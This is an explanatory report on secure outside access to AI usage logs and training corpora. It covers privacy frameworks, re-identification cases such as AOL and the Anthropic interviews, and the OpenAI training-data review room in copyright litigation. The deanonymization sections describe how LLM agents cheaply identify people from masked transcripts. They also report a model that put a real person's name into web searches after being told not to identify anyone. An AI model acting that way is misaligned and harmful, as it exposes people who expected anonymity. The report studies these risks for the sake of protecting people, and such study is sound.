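# How outsiders can inspect AI usage logs and training data securely

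## What outsiders want to inspect and how they can be let in

Outsiders regularly ask to examine two kinds of records that AI companies keep. A usage log records what users or software agents sent to an AI system and what it returned. A training corpus is the text, images or other data on which a company trained a model. Copyright owners want to search these records for their own works, auditors want to test a company's safety claims against them, and social scientists want to know how people use chatbots. Both kinds of records contain trade secrets and private information about people who never agreed to share it with outsiders. The data holder, meaning the company or agency that keeps the records and grants access to them, therefore rarely hands over a copy. Instead, it offers something narrower, such as an hour at a supervised computer or a table of percentages.

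### What a usage log holds

Anyone can download WildChat, a collection of about 4.7 million ChatGPT conversations. Researchers gathered it between April 2023 and July 2025 by offering free chatbot access to people who agreed to share their chats. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) lists the fields in each record: the full conversation, the model, the time, the number of turns, the language, the results of automated moderation, the user's country and state, the request header (technical details that a browser sends with each request) and a hashed IP address. Hashing hides the address by replacing it with a string of characters, but the same address always produces the same string, so conversations from one address can still be matched.

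A company's own log holds more about each user than WildChat does. ChatGPT users can export their histories, and for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) researchers collected 300 of these exports from volunteers. The files included names, phone numbers, email addresses, every message with its creation time, users' ratings of answers, and the PDFs and images they had uploaded. The study required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so these were committed users. They averaged about 460 conversations each over 714 days, while the average WildChat user was active for about two days. Two years of one person's questions probably mention a job, a town and an illness or two, far more than two days of questions about spreadsheets would reveal.

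Logs also differ in how reliably they link conversations to one person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, used logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identify users by account logins and cookies. It then repeated the analysis on WildChat, using hashed IP addresses to identify users. The researchers discarded 3,099 of those addresses, covering 677,000 conversations, because they probably belonged to shared networks. They considered the Copilot method far more reliable but could not release the Copilot data, so other researchers who want to check the work have to use WildChat.

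*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. By November 2026 an OpenAI executive put weekly users at 1.2 billion, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). OpenAI bases Signals, its public statistics on ChatGPT use, on 100,000 messages a month, or roughly one message in 780,000 at the July 2025 volume.

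OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it retains "certain data" and that legal developments may affect retention for some services, but it does not say how long it keeps the data. The exported histories suggest that a conversation can remain stored for two years or more if the user does not delete it.

Some users and products are left out of the data that outsiders see. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* listed the exclusions for the edition of Signals that ran to December 2025: users who had opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that the company had deactivated or banned. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It leaves out enterprise customers and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it probably underrepresents business and technical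 work, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which followed a 0.1% sample of new accounts, also excludes banned users and minors. Most of these exclusions make sense for privacy and are tolerable for economic research, but they make the data nearly useless for studying misuse, since banned accounts are where one would expect to find the worst conversations.

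### What a training corpus holds

A record in a training corpus is typically a document, such as a web page, a book or a file of computer code, sometimes with little attached except the address it came from. The corpora behind leading language models contain trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The records have no account names to remove, though the text itself mentions many people. Unlike a usage log, the corpus that trained a given model does not keep growing. An outsider needs to know which documents remained after the company's filtering and which model they trained. For this reason, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) called for developers to record the provenance of all training data, and for shared standards for such audit trails. Without an audit trail, a person searching a corpus cannot easily tell whether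 it is the one that trained the model.

Usage logs and training data also overlap, so someone's private chat can turn up in either. OpenAI may train on conversations from its consumer services unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models) unless the customer agrees.

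### Who asks, and what they need

A litigant needs specific examples rather than averages. A newspaper that accuses a company of copying its articles, for instance, has to find those articles in the training data or find conversations in which the model reproduced them.

Auditors start from a claim the company has made. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. For example, if a company claims that its filters stop almost every request for help with a cyberattack, the auditor needs to see attempts that the filters caught and, much more importantly, attempts that they missed.

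Researchers mostly want to find patterns. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* draws on 37,845 conversations and reports only aggregates, as is typical of such studies. A regulator wants evidence that a company complied with a rule, and may not need to read the records itself. Brundage and colleagues note that governments usually leave the auditing to others, while setting standards and enforcing them after a violation.

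Some of these needs are harder to reconcile with privacy than others. The researcher's needs are the easiest to meet, because a percentage identifies almost nobody. A litigant may need exact words, which are the most revealing thing in a log. The auditor perhaps has the hardest job, because confirming a company's claim depends on records the auditor might not have seen.

### From a full copy to a single number

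The main forms of access run from the one that leaves the outsider holding the most to the one that leaves them holding the least:

- With a full copy, the outsider receives the records and can do whatever the law and any contract allow.
- For a de-identified sample, the data holder picks a subset and removes or masks names and other details that point to a person.
- In a review room, outsiders read or search the data on an isolated computer, under supervision, and may not copy it.
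- A clean room is a controlled computing environment where two parties analyse their datasets together and only approved aggregates leave.
- A secure enclave runs the analysis in a hardware-protected part of a processor, whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read.
- An aggregate-only query system accepts questions about the data and returns counts or summaries, never the records.
- Under third-party auditing, as Avin and colleagues describe it, an auditor sees restricted records and then either vouches for the company's claim or releases anonymised or aggregated results.
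- For noisy statistics, the data holder adds random error to published tables so that no one person's data shows through (differential privacy is the mathematical form of this).
- A single published statistic, such as 1.2 billion weekly users, exposes nobody and gives an outsider nothing to check it against.

This order reflects what people take away, not how much they learn. A lawyer who spends a week in a review room with an entire corpus may leave with a few pages of notes and know far more than a researcher who has a small sample at home.

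### Structured access

Most of the forms in the middle of that list count as structured access, which means letting outsiders use a system or dataset through a controlled interface instead of giving them a copy. The term comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which was about AI models rather than data. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI let approved users access over the internet while keeping the model on its own servers. He says such an arrangement needs controls on who may use the system and for what, as well as controls that stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get around those limits.

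Shevlane gave two general reasons to distrust disclosure as a way to control what people do: the giver cannot take information back, and the recipient can pass it on. Both reasons apply to a chat log at least as strongly as to a model.

But he also argued that selective disclosure works well for facts such as medical data, where a holder can reveal some and keep others private. It fails for something like a weapon blueprint, because no version of the blueprint teaches only the good uses. This distinction puts log inspection closer to structured transparency, an older idea he discusses, which sets rules for who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. The standard example is a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about its contents.

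The comparison to a dog is good but slightly flattering, because the dog answers one question chosen in advance. People who inspect an AI company's records often learn what to ask only after reading some of them.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) applied the idea of structured access to outside research. They looked for the "minimal sufficient access," the least a researcher needs to do the work. From a review of published papers and interviews with AI researchers, they built a taxonomy of access with five groups: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it (giving it further training), inspecting its internals, modifying them, and a "meta" group that includes inspecting training data. They found that a lack of information about a model often kept researchers from drawing conclusions about why it behaved as it did. They recommended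 that companies build research interfaces and tell trusted users more about the datasets behind their models.

That taxonomy has no entry for usage logs. In 2023, outsiders mostly scrutinized the model itself. Less than three years later, the list of access types in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes system logs, monitoring dashboards and user complaints. Developers' objections have changed less. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes an unsolved problem: how to give outsiders enough access for independent work while addressing developers' concerns about stolen intellectual property and misuse. "Minimal sufficient access" does not solve this problem, because someone still has to decide what is sufficient, and usually only the data holder knows what data exists.

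### The Five Safes

National statistical offices face a similar problem with census and tax data, and many manage it with a framework called the Five Safes. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) describes it as a way to split the risk of disclosure into five parts (projects, people, settings, data and outputs) and make a suitable choice for each. The UK's Office for National Statistics and Health Data Research UK use it, according to *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022).

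A university team might ask a chatbot company for a year of conversations to find out how often tenants ask about eviction and whether the answers are right. *Safe projects* means that a panel approves this purpose and agrees that it needs chat logs. *Safe people* means that the researchers complete confidentiality training and sign an agreement with penalties. They work in a *safe setting*, a locked-down computer from which they cannot send files. The company makes the *data* safer by deleting account details, masking names and addresses in messages, and supplying only conversations about renting. Finally, a checker reviews the *outputs* before they leave, and would refuse a table showing that two tenants in a named village had asked about rent arrears.

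Project approval is a weak point. *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) argues that a malicious applicant can describe a harmless study and then run a different one. Banning that person later does not undo the harm. Honest projects can also change after approval. For example, a company with no access of its own might team up with the researchers and link the sensitive data to its own records. Checking outputs takes a lot of skilled human labour, and there are not enough people to do it.

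The framework also has a gap when applied to AI companies. All five parts concern disclosure, and none covers whether the team received *all* the conversations about eviction or only those in which the chatbot did well. A statistical office usually has little to gain from hiding rows of a census, but an AI company that answers such a request is choosing the evidence about its own product.

### Two tests for any arrangement

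Any form of access therefore needs two tests. The first measures re-identification risk, which is how easily someone could work out who a de-identified record is about. The second measures audit completeness, which is how much of the information needed to answer the outsider's question is in the records shown.

Completeness is harder to check from outside, because a missing record leaves no trace in the records that remain. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, protecting whistleblowers, and drawing adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Only the highest of their four levels of assurance includes reliable detection of selective disclosure, and they consider that level infeasible today.

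Removing personal details from a dataset can make it less useful to auditors. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real conversations with several chatbots, used a tool called Presidio to find and mask personal details. It removed messages if Presidio did not support the language or if personal details might remain, which eliminated 86,571 of 1,062,949 ChatGPT messages, about 8%. Presidio's language models covered 11 languages but not Arabic, which OpenAI lists as one of the three leading non-English languages on ChatGPT. The filter made the dataset safer to share, but an auditor checking whether ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice in Arabic could search the whole dataset, find almost nothing, and wrongly conclude that there is no problem. Restoring the missing conversations would fix this but would expose the people whose details the tool could not mask.

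## How people were identified in published search logs and transcripts

In the summer of 2006, the internet company AOL posted on a public research website about 20 million search queries that some 658,000 of its American users had typed between March and May. AOL wanted to help academics, who had been pressing for such data, according to FPF's *The Curse of Dimensionality*, an article by the executive who became AOL's first chief privacy officer after the episode. The file identified each user by a number instead of an account name, and listed every search with its date and time and the domain of any site the person had clicked on.

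*New York Times* reporters soon identified user 4417749 from her searches (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006, *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*). She had looked for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in one subdivision of Gwinnett County, Georgia. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised the searches when a reporter read some of them to her. She had also searched for "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar". A stranger reading the log would have concluded that she was ill, but she routinely looked up medical conditions for worried friends.

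Removing names failed partly because people type identifying details into search boxes. In its *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* to the US Federal Trade Commission, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted 175 searches that appear to contain Social Security numbers, 8,457 with phone numbers and 10,835 with street addresses. A filter could have caught many of these.

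The other reason, which is harder to fix, is that AOL's number tied each person's searches together. None of the Arnold searches would have identified her on its own. If AOL had given every query a new number, the reporters would have had no number linking the search for landscapers to the search for somebody called Arnold elsewhere in the 20 million lines. But researchers would have lost the sequence of each person's searches, which is much of what makes a log worth studying.

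AOL took the file down after ten days, but other people had already copied it, and some built websites for searching it. "There is not a whole lot we can do," a spokesman said of Arnold.

### How harmless details single out one person

A quasi-identifier is a detail that is harmless alone but can identify someone in combination with others. In the classic example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. A zip code with 10,000 residents has about 5,000 women, and an 80-year span contains about 29,000 possible birth dates, so most of the women share their birth date with no other woman in the zip code.

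Conversations work the same way, except that the details arrive in no fixed order. Suppose that a chatbot user in a metropolitan area of 2 million people never gives a name, and that the proportions below are right:

1. The user mentions being a nurse. If 1 adult or child in 100 is a nurse, 20,000 people remain.
2. A question about night shifts mentions a children's ward. If 1 nurse in 20 works on one, 1,000 remain.
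3. Weeks later the user asks about schools for twins. If 1 in 50 of these nurses has twins, 20 remain.
4. The user wants help with a letter to a grandmother in Portuguese. If 1 in 40 could have written that, the expected number of other people who fit is about 0.5.

So more likely than not, nobody else fits. Multiplying like this assumes that the traits are unrelated. If the children's wards employ many Portuguese nurses, the traits together rule out fewer people. Identifying the user still requires an outside source that links the same details to a name, such as a hospital newsletter or a social media profile.

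A traditional defence, k-anonymity, is to blur a dataset until each record matches at least k − 1 others on every quasi-identifier, for example by replacing birth dates with birth years. This can work for a table with three columns, but search logs have so many dimensions that almost every user is unusual in some way. "Landscapers in Lilburn, Ga" might have to become "home and garden", and FPF concludes that the necessary blurring would destroy most of the logs' value.

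*Broken Promises of Privacy* (Ohm, 2009) already described faith in anonymisation as a mistake. For years afterwards, free text still had some protection because a person had to read it and follow up the clues.

### The Anthropic interviews

On December 4, 2025, the AI company Anthropic (2025) published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews about AI at work. Its chatbot, Claude, conducted the interviews, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes each. The participants, recruited through crowdworker platforms, were 1,000 people from a general range of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. All had consented to publication, and Anthropic had redacted some details.

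Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify some of the scientists. The interviewer had asked each of them to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. A project is an excellent quasi-identifier because few people work on any one narrow problem, and they publish the results under their names. Li used a language model to pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model, with web search, then looked for publications that fitted each interview and rated its own confidence. It rated seven matches "very high", and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Some were dissertations, which point to one person because they have a single author, whereas a paper with five authors would only narrow the field to five. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

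The success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Six of 24 is 25%, but six of the 125 scientists is about 5%. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their system named 11, and they judged nine of those correct. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the model reached the same person in at least three of four runs. They accepted 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repeated runs help to weed out lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake in all four, and none of these researchers had a list of the real participants to check against.

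Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily, and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description and, as of January 8, 2026, had done nothing further. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) that the company follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

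This is a decent answer on whether Anthropic had permission to publish, but a weaker one on what the participants expected. The script for the general workforce promised participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Li points out that follow-up questions drew out details gradually, so a participant could easily reveal more than any single answer would suggest. Some scientists had admitted doubting their technical skills or had criticised colleagues.

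### Testing identification at scale

To measure properly how well a system identifies people, researchers need test cases where they already know who each person is. They usually report recall, the share of all the people in the test whom the system correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. A cautious system that names only two people out of 100, and gets both right, has 100% precision but 2% recall.

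Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each user and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the identifications it made were correct. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

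In a larger test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, their language-model system found 45.1% of the matches. A method adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, which needs structured data such as lists of cities and employers, found 0.1%. They also split Reddit users' film discussions in two and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Longer chat histories probably also make people easier to match.

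These tests probably overstate an attacker's success, because people who put a LinkedIn address on a forum profile are making little effort to stay anonymous. Wen and Li's 822 synthetic interviews have a similar bias, because they were based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models identified 47–48% of these people. On average, the models tested confidently and correctly identified about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share their credits with large casts.

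The models' reported confidence also helped separate correct guesses from wrong ones. For the six strongest configurations with web search, precision was 18–45% across all guesses but 89–97% among the confident ones. An attacker could therefore discard most of the bad guesses without checking them.

Masking names did little to prevent these identifications. Wen and Li ran Presidio, the masking tool used on ShareChat, on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them, because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name. The redaction of the ChatGPT conversations produced in court has the same weakness. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but an auditor can hardly accept a log in which the data holder has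 changed the facts.

Even a text with no biographical details may be identifiable by its style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, without web access or a list of candidates, identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews that had never been public. It also gave the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Weaker models did far worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified the reviewer for 5.4% of the reviews, according to *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026). Success depended on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data, so people who have published a lot are most at risk. Most chatbot users have not, and a hurried question about a spreadsheet probably shows less of a person's style than a peer review.

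### Why a lower price changes the risk

Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous users long relied on "practical obscurity", meaning that others could identify them in theory, but identifying many people was too expensive. The models in their study mostly used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but at a far lower cost.

The price of investigating each record matters most when few of the records are identifiable. If 100,000 chat histories were published and 3% could be traced to a person, an investigator who charged $300 per history would need $30 million to go through them all, or $10,000 for each person found. Nobody would pay that without a particular target in mind. At $2 per history, the whole search would cost $200,000, or about $67 per person found, and a blackmailer could search the file without suspecting anyone in advance.

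*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, a December 2026 study that the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 covered in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), found that an AI agent matched professional investigators' results for $16, while the investigators cost roughly $300. The researchers also produced long personal files on about 140 consenting volunteers, at roughly $100 each. Of the 89 who read theirs in full, 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them, and one found that the agent had uncovered an affair. The study profiled volunteers rather than matching anonymous records to people, but it shows how much a stranger could cheaply learn about someone once a record is linked to a name.

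People in a published dataset can also become easier to identify over time. Li noted that some of the scientists had described papers still under review. Their interviews will be easier to match once those papers are published.

### Chat datasets that anyone can download

WildChat's hashed IP addresses link a person's conversations much as AOL's numbers linked searches, though usually over a shorter period. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, even though users did not have to create an account or enter any personal details. It also concluded that existing methods for detecting personal information were limited. The researchers notified the dataset's maintainers of the sensitive examples. Li notes that, in other work, researchers had already matched ChatGPT logs to published articles that contained the machine-written text. A chatbot's answer can thus become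 a quasi-identifier when the user publishes it.

Name masking is the usual protection for such releases. Wen and Li list WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M (a collection of conversations with many different models) and SWE-chat (sessions with coding agents) among the datasets that use it. Their 85.3% figure comes from interviews chosen because they were identifiable, so it does not estimate how many people in WildChat could be identified. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that.

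Outsiders can use these datasets to study any question they like, but Anthropic notes that the datasets skew towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI. A search of WildChat can show that a kind of conversation happens, but not how often it happens on ChatGPT.

### Whether an approved reader would try

Defenders of controlled access can reasonably reply that even if someone could identify the person in a record, an approved reader may not try. Anyone with an internet connection could get AOL's file, including people AOL could never have found or punished. An approved reader has signed an agreement and could lose their job for breaking it. FPF is pessimistic about public releases, but it considers de-identification feasible for more limited datasets that stay private under legal and technical controls.

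The experiments support this reply better than one might expect. Most of the attacks needed a digital copy of the text and a machine that could search the web, and a reader at an isolated computer has neither. That reader could still remember a subdivision in Gwinnett County and look it up at home, or recognise a colleague by accident, but could do this for only a handful of people. Supervision therefore restores much of the limit on how many people one reader can identify, which easy web search had removed.

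The reader's software must be controlled too. A researcher with no interest in anyone's identity might ask an AI agent to sort transcripts by topic and let it search the web for context. Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, and in many cases the models gave no name. In 37% of those cases, however, the person's name had already appeared in the search results, and in one of those the model had typed the real name into two of its queries. Disconnecting the agent from the web would stop these searches but would not remove what a model learned in training. Three models that run on a user's own hardware identified between 15% and 28% of the synthetic interviews without searching.

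## The locked review room for OpenAI's training data

In September 2024, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders inspect its training data for the first time, according to Futurism, a technology news site. The outsiders were lawyers and experts for a group of authors, including Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, who had sued the company for using their books without permission. They were to work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and the data would stay there.

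Rao and Crudo (2025), in *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation*, call the agreement in that case, Tremblay v. OpenAI, one of the first standalone protocols for inspecting training data. Litigants elsewhere soon borrowed it. Ten days after it was filed, a New York judge approved a very similar protocol for The New York Times, the Daily News and several other newspapers. The clauses on notes, printouts and non-disclosure agreements even have the same numbers in both texts. The fuller details below come from the New York text, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2024).

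### The rules of the room

Everyone who enters must show identification, sign a visitors' log and accept a non-disclosure agreement. In the New York version, OpenAI receives each person's name at least five business days before the first visit, and the log records when people come and go. The data is labelled "attorneys' eyes only", which normally restricts evidence to outside lawyers and approved experts. A Times reporter therefore probably could not come in to look for her own articles, even though she would recognise them at a glance.

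OpenAI chooses where the room is, either at its own offices or at another secure location. The room is open from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days, and visitors must give five days' notice. With prior notice, they can also leave automated searches running day and night.

In Tremblay, the computer had no connection to the internet or to any shared network. The New York protocol allows one connection, from a laptop in the room to the machine that holds the data. OpenAI supplies search tools and a file that lists the datasets and describes their layout. Visitors who want other software must have a licence, pay for it and deliver it seven days ahead, and OpenAI may refuse it on reasonable grounds.

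Visitors leave phones, cameras and storage drives outside. OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to make sure nobody copies the data. It also provides an unmonitored second room nearby, with internet access, where the visitors can talk.

Visitors take notes on a separate computer. They may record file names, numbers of hits and match scores, but may not copy any of the data. For example, a lawyer could write that a search for one article produced 14 hits in a particular file, but could not paste in the passages. At the end of the day the visitors copy their notes onto a drive under OpenAI's supervision, and they may not encrypt them. The protocol preserves the usual legal protection for lawyers' working papers, but does not explicitly ban OpenAI's lawyers from reading the notes. Anthropic accepted a clearer rule when a different group of authors sued it. Under the *Joint Stipulation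 and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), the company's lawyers should not review the visitors' electronic notes.

To get text out of the room, visitors save the passages they want in a folder called "Print Request", with the file name and line numbers of each. They may request only "reasonable and limited portions" that they need for court papers. OpenAI then has seven business days to provide electronic copies or object that the request is excessive or unjustified. If it objects, the two sides must confer within three business days, and if they still disagree, the visitors can go to the judge. OpenAI also learns from each request which passages its opponents consider useful, which is a real disadvantage for them in a lawsuit.

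These rules protect the people mentioned in the data fairly well, since visitors cannot take the text away and run an AI agent on it. They do less to ensure that the data is complete. OpenAI promised the Times the training data for ChatGPT's models "that it locates after a reasonable search", so the Times has to trust OpenAI's choice of what to put in the room. Cryptographic proof of which data a model was trained on could in principle remove the need for that trust, but the protocol does not require it.

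### Borrowed from patent cases

Patent lawyers would recognise nearly all of this arrangement. A company that accuses a rival of using its patented method in a program often has to read the program's source code, which the rival guards closely. The federal court in San Francisco publishes a model protective order for these cases, which requires the code to be kept on a secured computer without internet access in a locked room. Reviewers may not copy the code, except for paper copies of limited portions, and the owner may watch them only to prevent unauthorised copying.

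The New York protocol requires OpenAI to install the visitors' software on the "Source Code Computers", although the room is for training data. Whoever adapted the borrowed text evidently missed the phrase. The phrase also appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2025), which applies nearly the same rules to data that Microsoft used in the later stages of training OpenAI's models.

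Training data is far larger than source code. Rao and Crudo point out that Facebook's app had about 100 million lines of code, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. An expert in a patent case can find the relevant source files and read them, but reading Llama 3's training data at 300 tokens a minute without stopping would take about 95,000 years. Visitors to a training-data room therefore spend most of their effort running software, and whether that software works matters more than the rules about notes and cameras.

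In Tremblay, searches were sometimes too slow to be useful. The authors' team cancelled a search for a single book in one of OpenAI's datasets because it would have taken more than six hours. The parties in the record companies' lawsuit against Udio, which makes an AI music generator, planned better for the kind of data involved. Udio let the record companies run Audible Magic, a program that recognises recordings, on its training audio.

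Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that by February 2025 a court had also ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset, English Colang, in its native form. The judge let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications secret, and told both sides to file an updated plan, also secret, for protecting it from hackers. A full copy makes searching much easier, since the experts can build their own index and run as many queries as they like. But the order covers only one dataset, and the public cannot tell what share of the training data it makes up.

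### The publishers' first weeks

The Times and the other newspapers booked their first inspection two business days after the judge approved their protocol. By November 1, 2024, they were in their third week of inspection and wanted the judge to step in, while OpenAI said there was nothing to decide. In a joint letter, the two sides gave very different accounts of the inspection.

According to the newspapers, nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week cost them many hours of access. They said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software, delayed or botched the installation of other packages, and shut down searches that were still running. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room and were "nowhere near done", but they had found millions of the newspapers' works in the data.

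OpenAI blamed the newspapers' consultants, saying they had overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches. It said the disruptions stopped once the consultants followed its advice on managing the machine's resources. It had set up several hundred terabytes of text for the plaintiffs' exclusive use, built a powerful virtual machine (a simulated computer running on shared hardware) and installed hundreds of tools. But it complained of hundreds of irrelevant requests, including some for map and audio software and some for software that did not exist. It added that plaintiffs in other cases had inspected the data smoothly.

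Both accounts could be largely true. Consultants who have never worked with a company's storage system will write bad queries at first, and will probably ask for more tools than they need because each forgotten one could mean another week's wait. OpenAI's own engineers would make fewer mistakes, but they were not doing the searching. The letter does show that the room worked well enough for outsiders to establish within three weeks, despite the disruptions, that OpenAI's data held very large quantities of the newspapers' work, although establishing exactly which works it held was much harder.

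### The lost search results

On November 14, 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines. In a letter to the judge on November 20, the newspapers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not its folder structure and file names. The newspapers told the judge that without those, they could not determine where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models, and that they had to redo a week of work. They also said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional.

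OpenAI replied on November 22 that the newspapers had caused the problem themselves. It said a configuration change they requested had removed the folders and some file names from a drive intended as a temporary cache, but there was "no reason to think that any files were actually lost". OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states more strongly that the newspapers were using the drive incorrectly, that no actual data was lost, and that they only had to run their searches again.

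Neither side suggests that any of OpenAI's training data disappeared. They disagree about whether search results count as lost when the text survives but its location does not. The newspapers have the better argument. If a search finds an article in a folder of GPT-4's training data, the location connects the article to GPT-4, and without it the lawyer has only a copy of an article that the newspaper already owned.

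OpenAI is right that the searches could be repeated, but "only" somewhat understates the loss of a week of experts' time. The accident also exposes a weakness in the arrangement that would exist even if everyone were honest. Visitors could not take the data away, so their detailed results stayed on machines that their opponent ran. The protocol did not require a nightly backup that neither side could alter, or a record of every change an engineer made to the machines. Together, these would have protected the work and settled the argument about who caused the loss.

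### Who should run the search

The newspapers had wanted OpenAI to do the searching from the start because, in their view, it had taken the articles and held the data. In the November letter, they asked the judge to make OpenAI identify which of their works it had used to train each family of models from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the newspapers had asserted claims over nearly 20 million works and were in effect demanding almost 500 million separate answers. It argued that court rules allowed it to open the data for inspection instead, in the form it kept in the ordinary course of business.

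The plan for a review room rested partly on OpenAI's claim, made at a hearing on September 12, 2024, that it did "not currently have tools to search" its training datasets efficiently. Its lawyers told the judge that searching would take either side a very long time. The judge asked why it would be more efficient for the plaintiffs to do the work, but let the inspection go ahead. Two weeks before the November letter, OpenAI offered to take over some of the more clearly defined searches, but it said the newspapers never sent the information it needed. The newspapers say they spent another three months after the erasure negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

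In July 2026 the news plaintiffs accused OpenAI of misleading the court, based on the April 2026 testimony of Vincent Monaco, an employee who spoke for the company under oath (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say he revealed that OpenAI had built tools to search its training data for the newspapers' content as part of Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure and prevent regurgitation, in which a model reproduces text from its training data. They also say that OpenAI made reduced versions of the resulting datasets, keeping the Times articles that a model was likely to regurgitate and removing the rest. They asked the judge to impose sanctions, mostly concerning a separate sample of ChatGPT conversations.

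If this account is right, the September 2024 statement left out something the judge needed to know. But most of the testimony is redacted in the public copy of the motion, and the word "efficiently" matters. A tool that collects Times articles to test a filter may miss many of them and still work, whereas a list of everything OpenAI copied should miss almost none. OpenAI had made a similar point in February 2025, when it told the court that the Giraffe tool did not work in a way that matched the newspapers' request. OpenAI could probably search for some of the newspapers' work much earlier than the court understood, but the public evidence does not show how completely.

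In August 2026 OpenAI responded to the newspapers' sanctions motion by accusing them of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued the motion mischaracterised events and treated routine practices in a hard-fought case as violations. The court has apparently not yet ruled on the motion. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that by early November the publishers were suing over 10.8 million works and awaiting a ruling on the main copyright claims.

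Making data available for inspection can achieve little if the inspectors don't know what they have been given. The newspapers had spent months trying to obtain a collection of 78 million ChatGPT conversations. In May 2026, News Plaintiffs report, OpenAI told them that the collection had been on the training-data machine since April 2025. OpenAI either did not know it was there or knew and did not say so. The searchers had access to the files for a year without knowing that these were the conversations they wanted.

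So neither side is an ideal searcher. OpenAI knows its systems and can search faster, but it gains if the search misses something, and outsiders cannot easily check a report that it found nothing. The newspapers have a strong incentive to be thorough, but they work slowly on unfamiliar machines and must pay experts.

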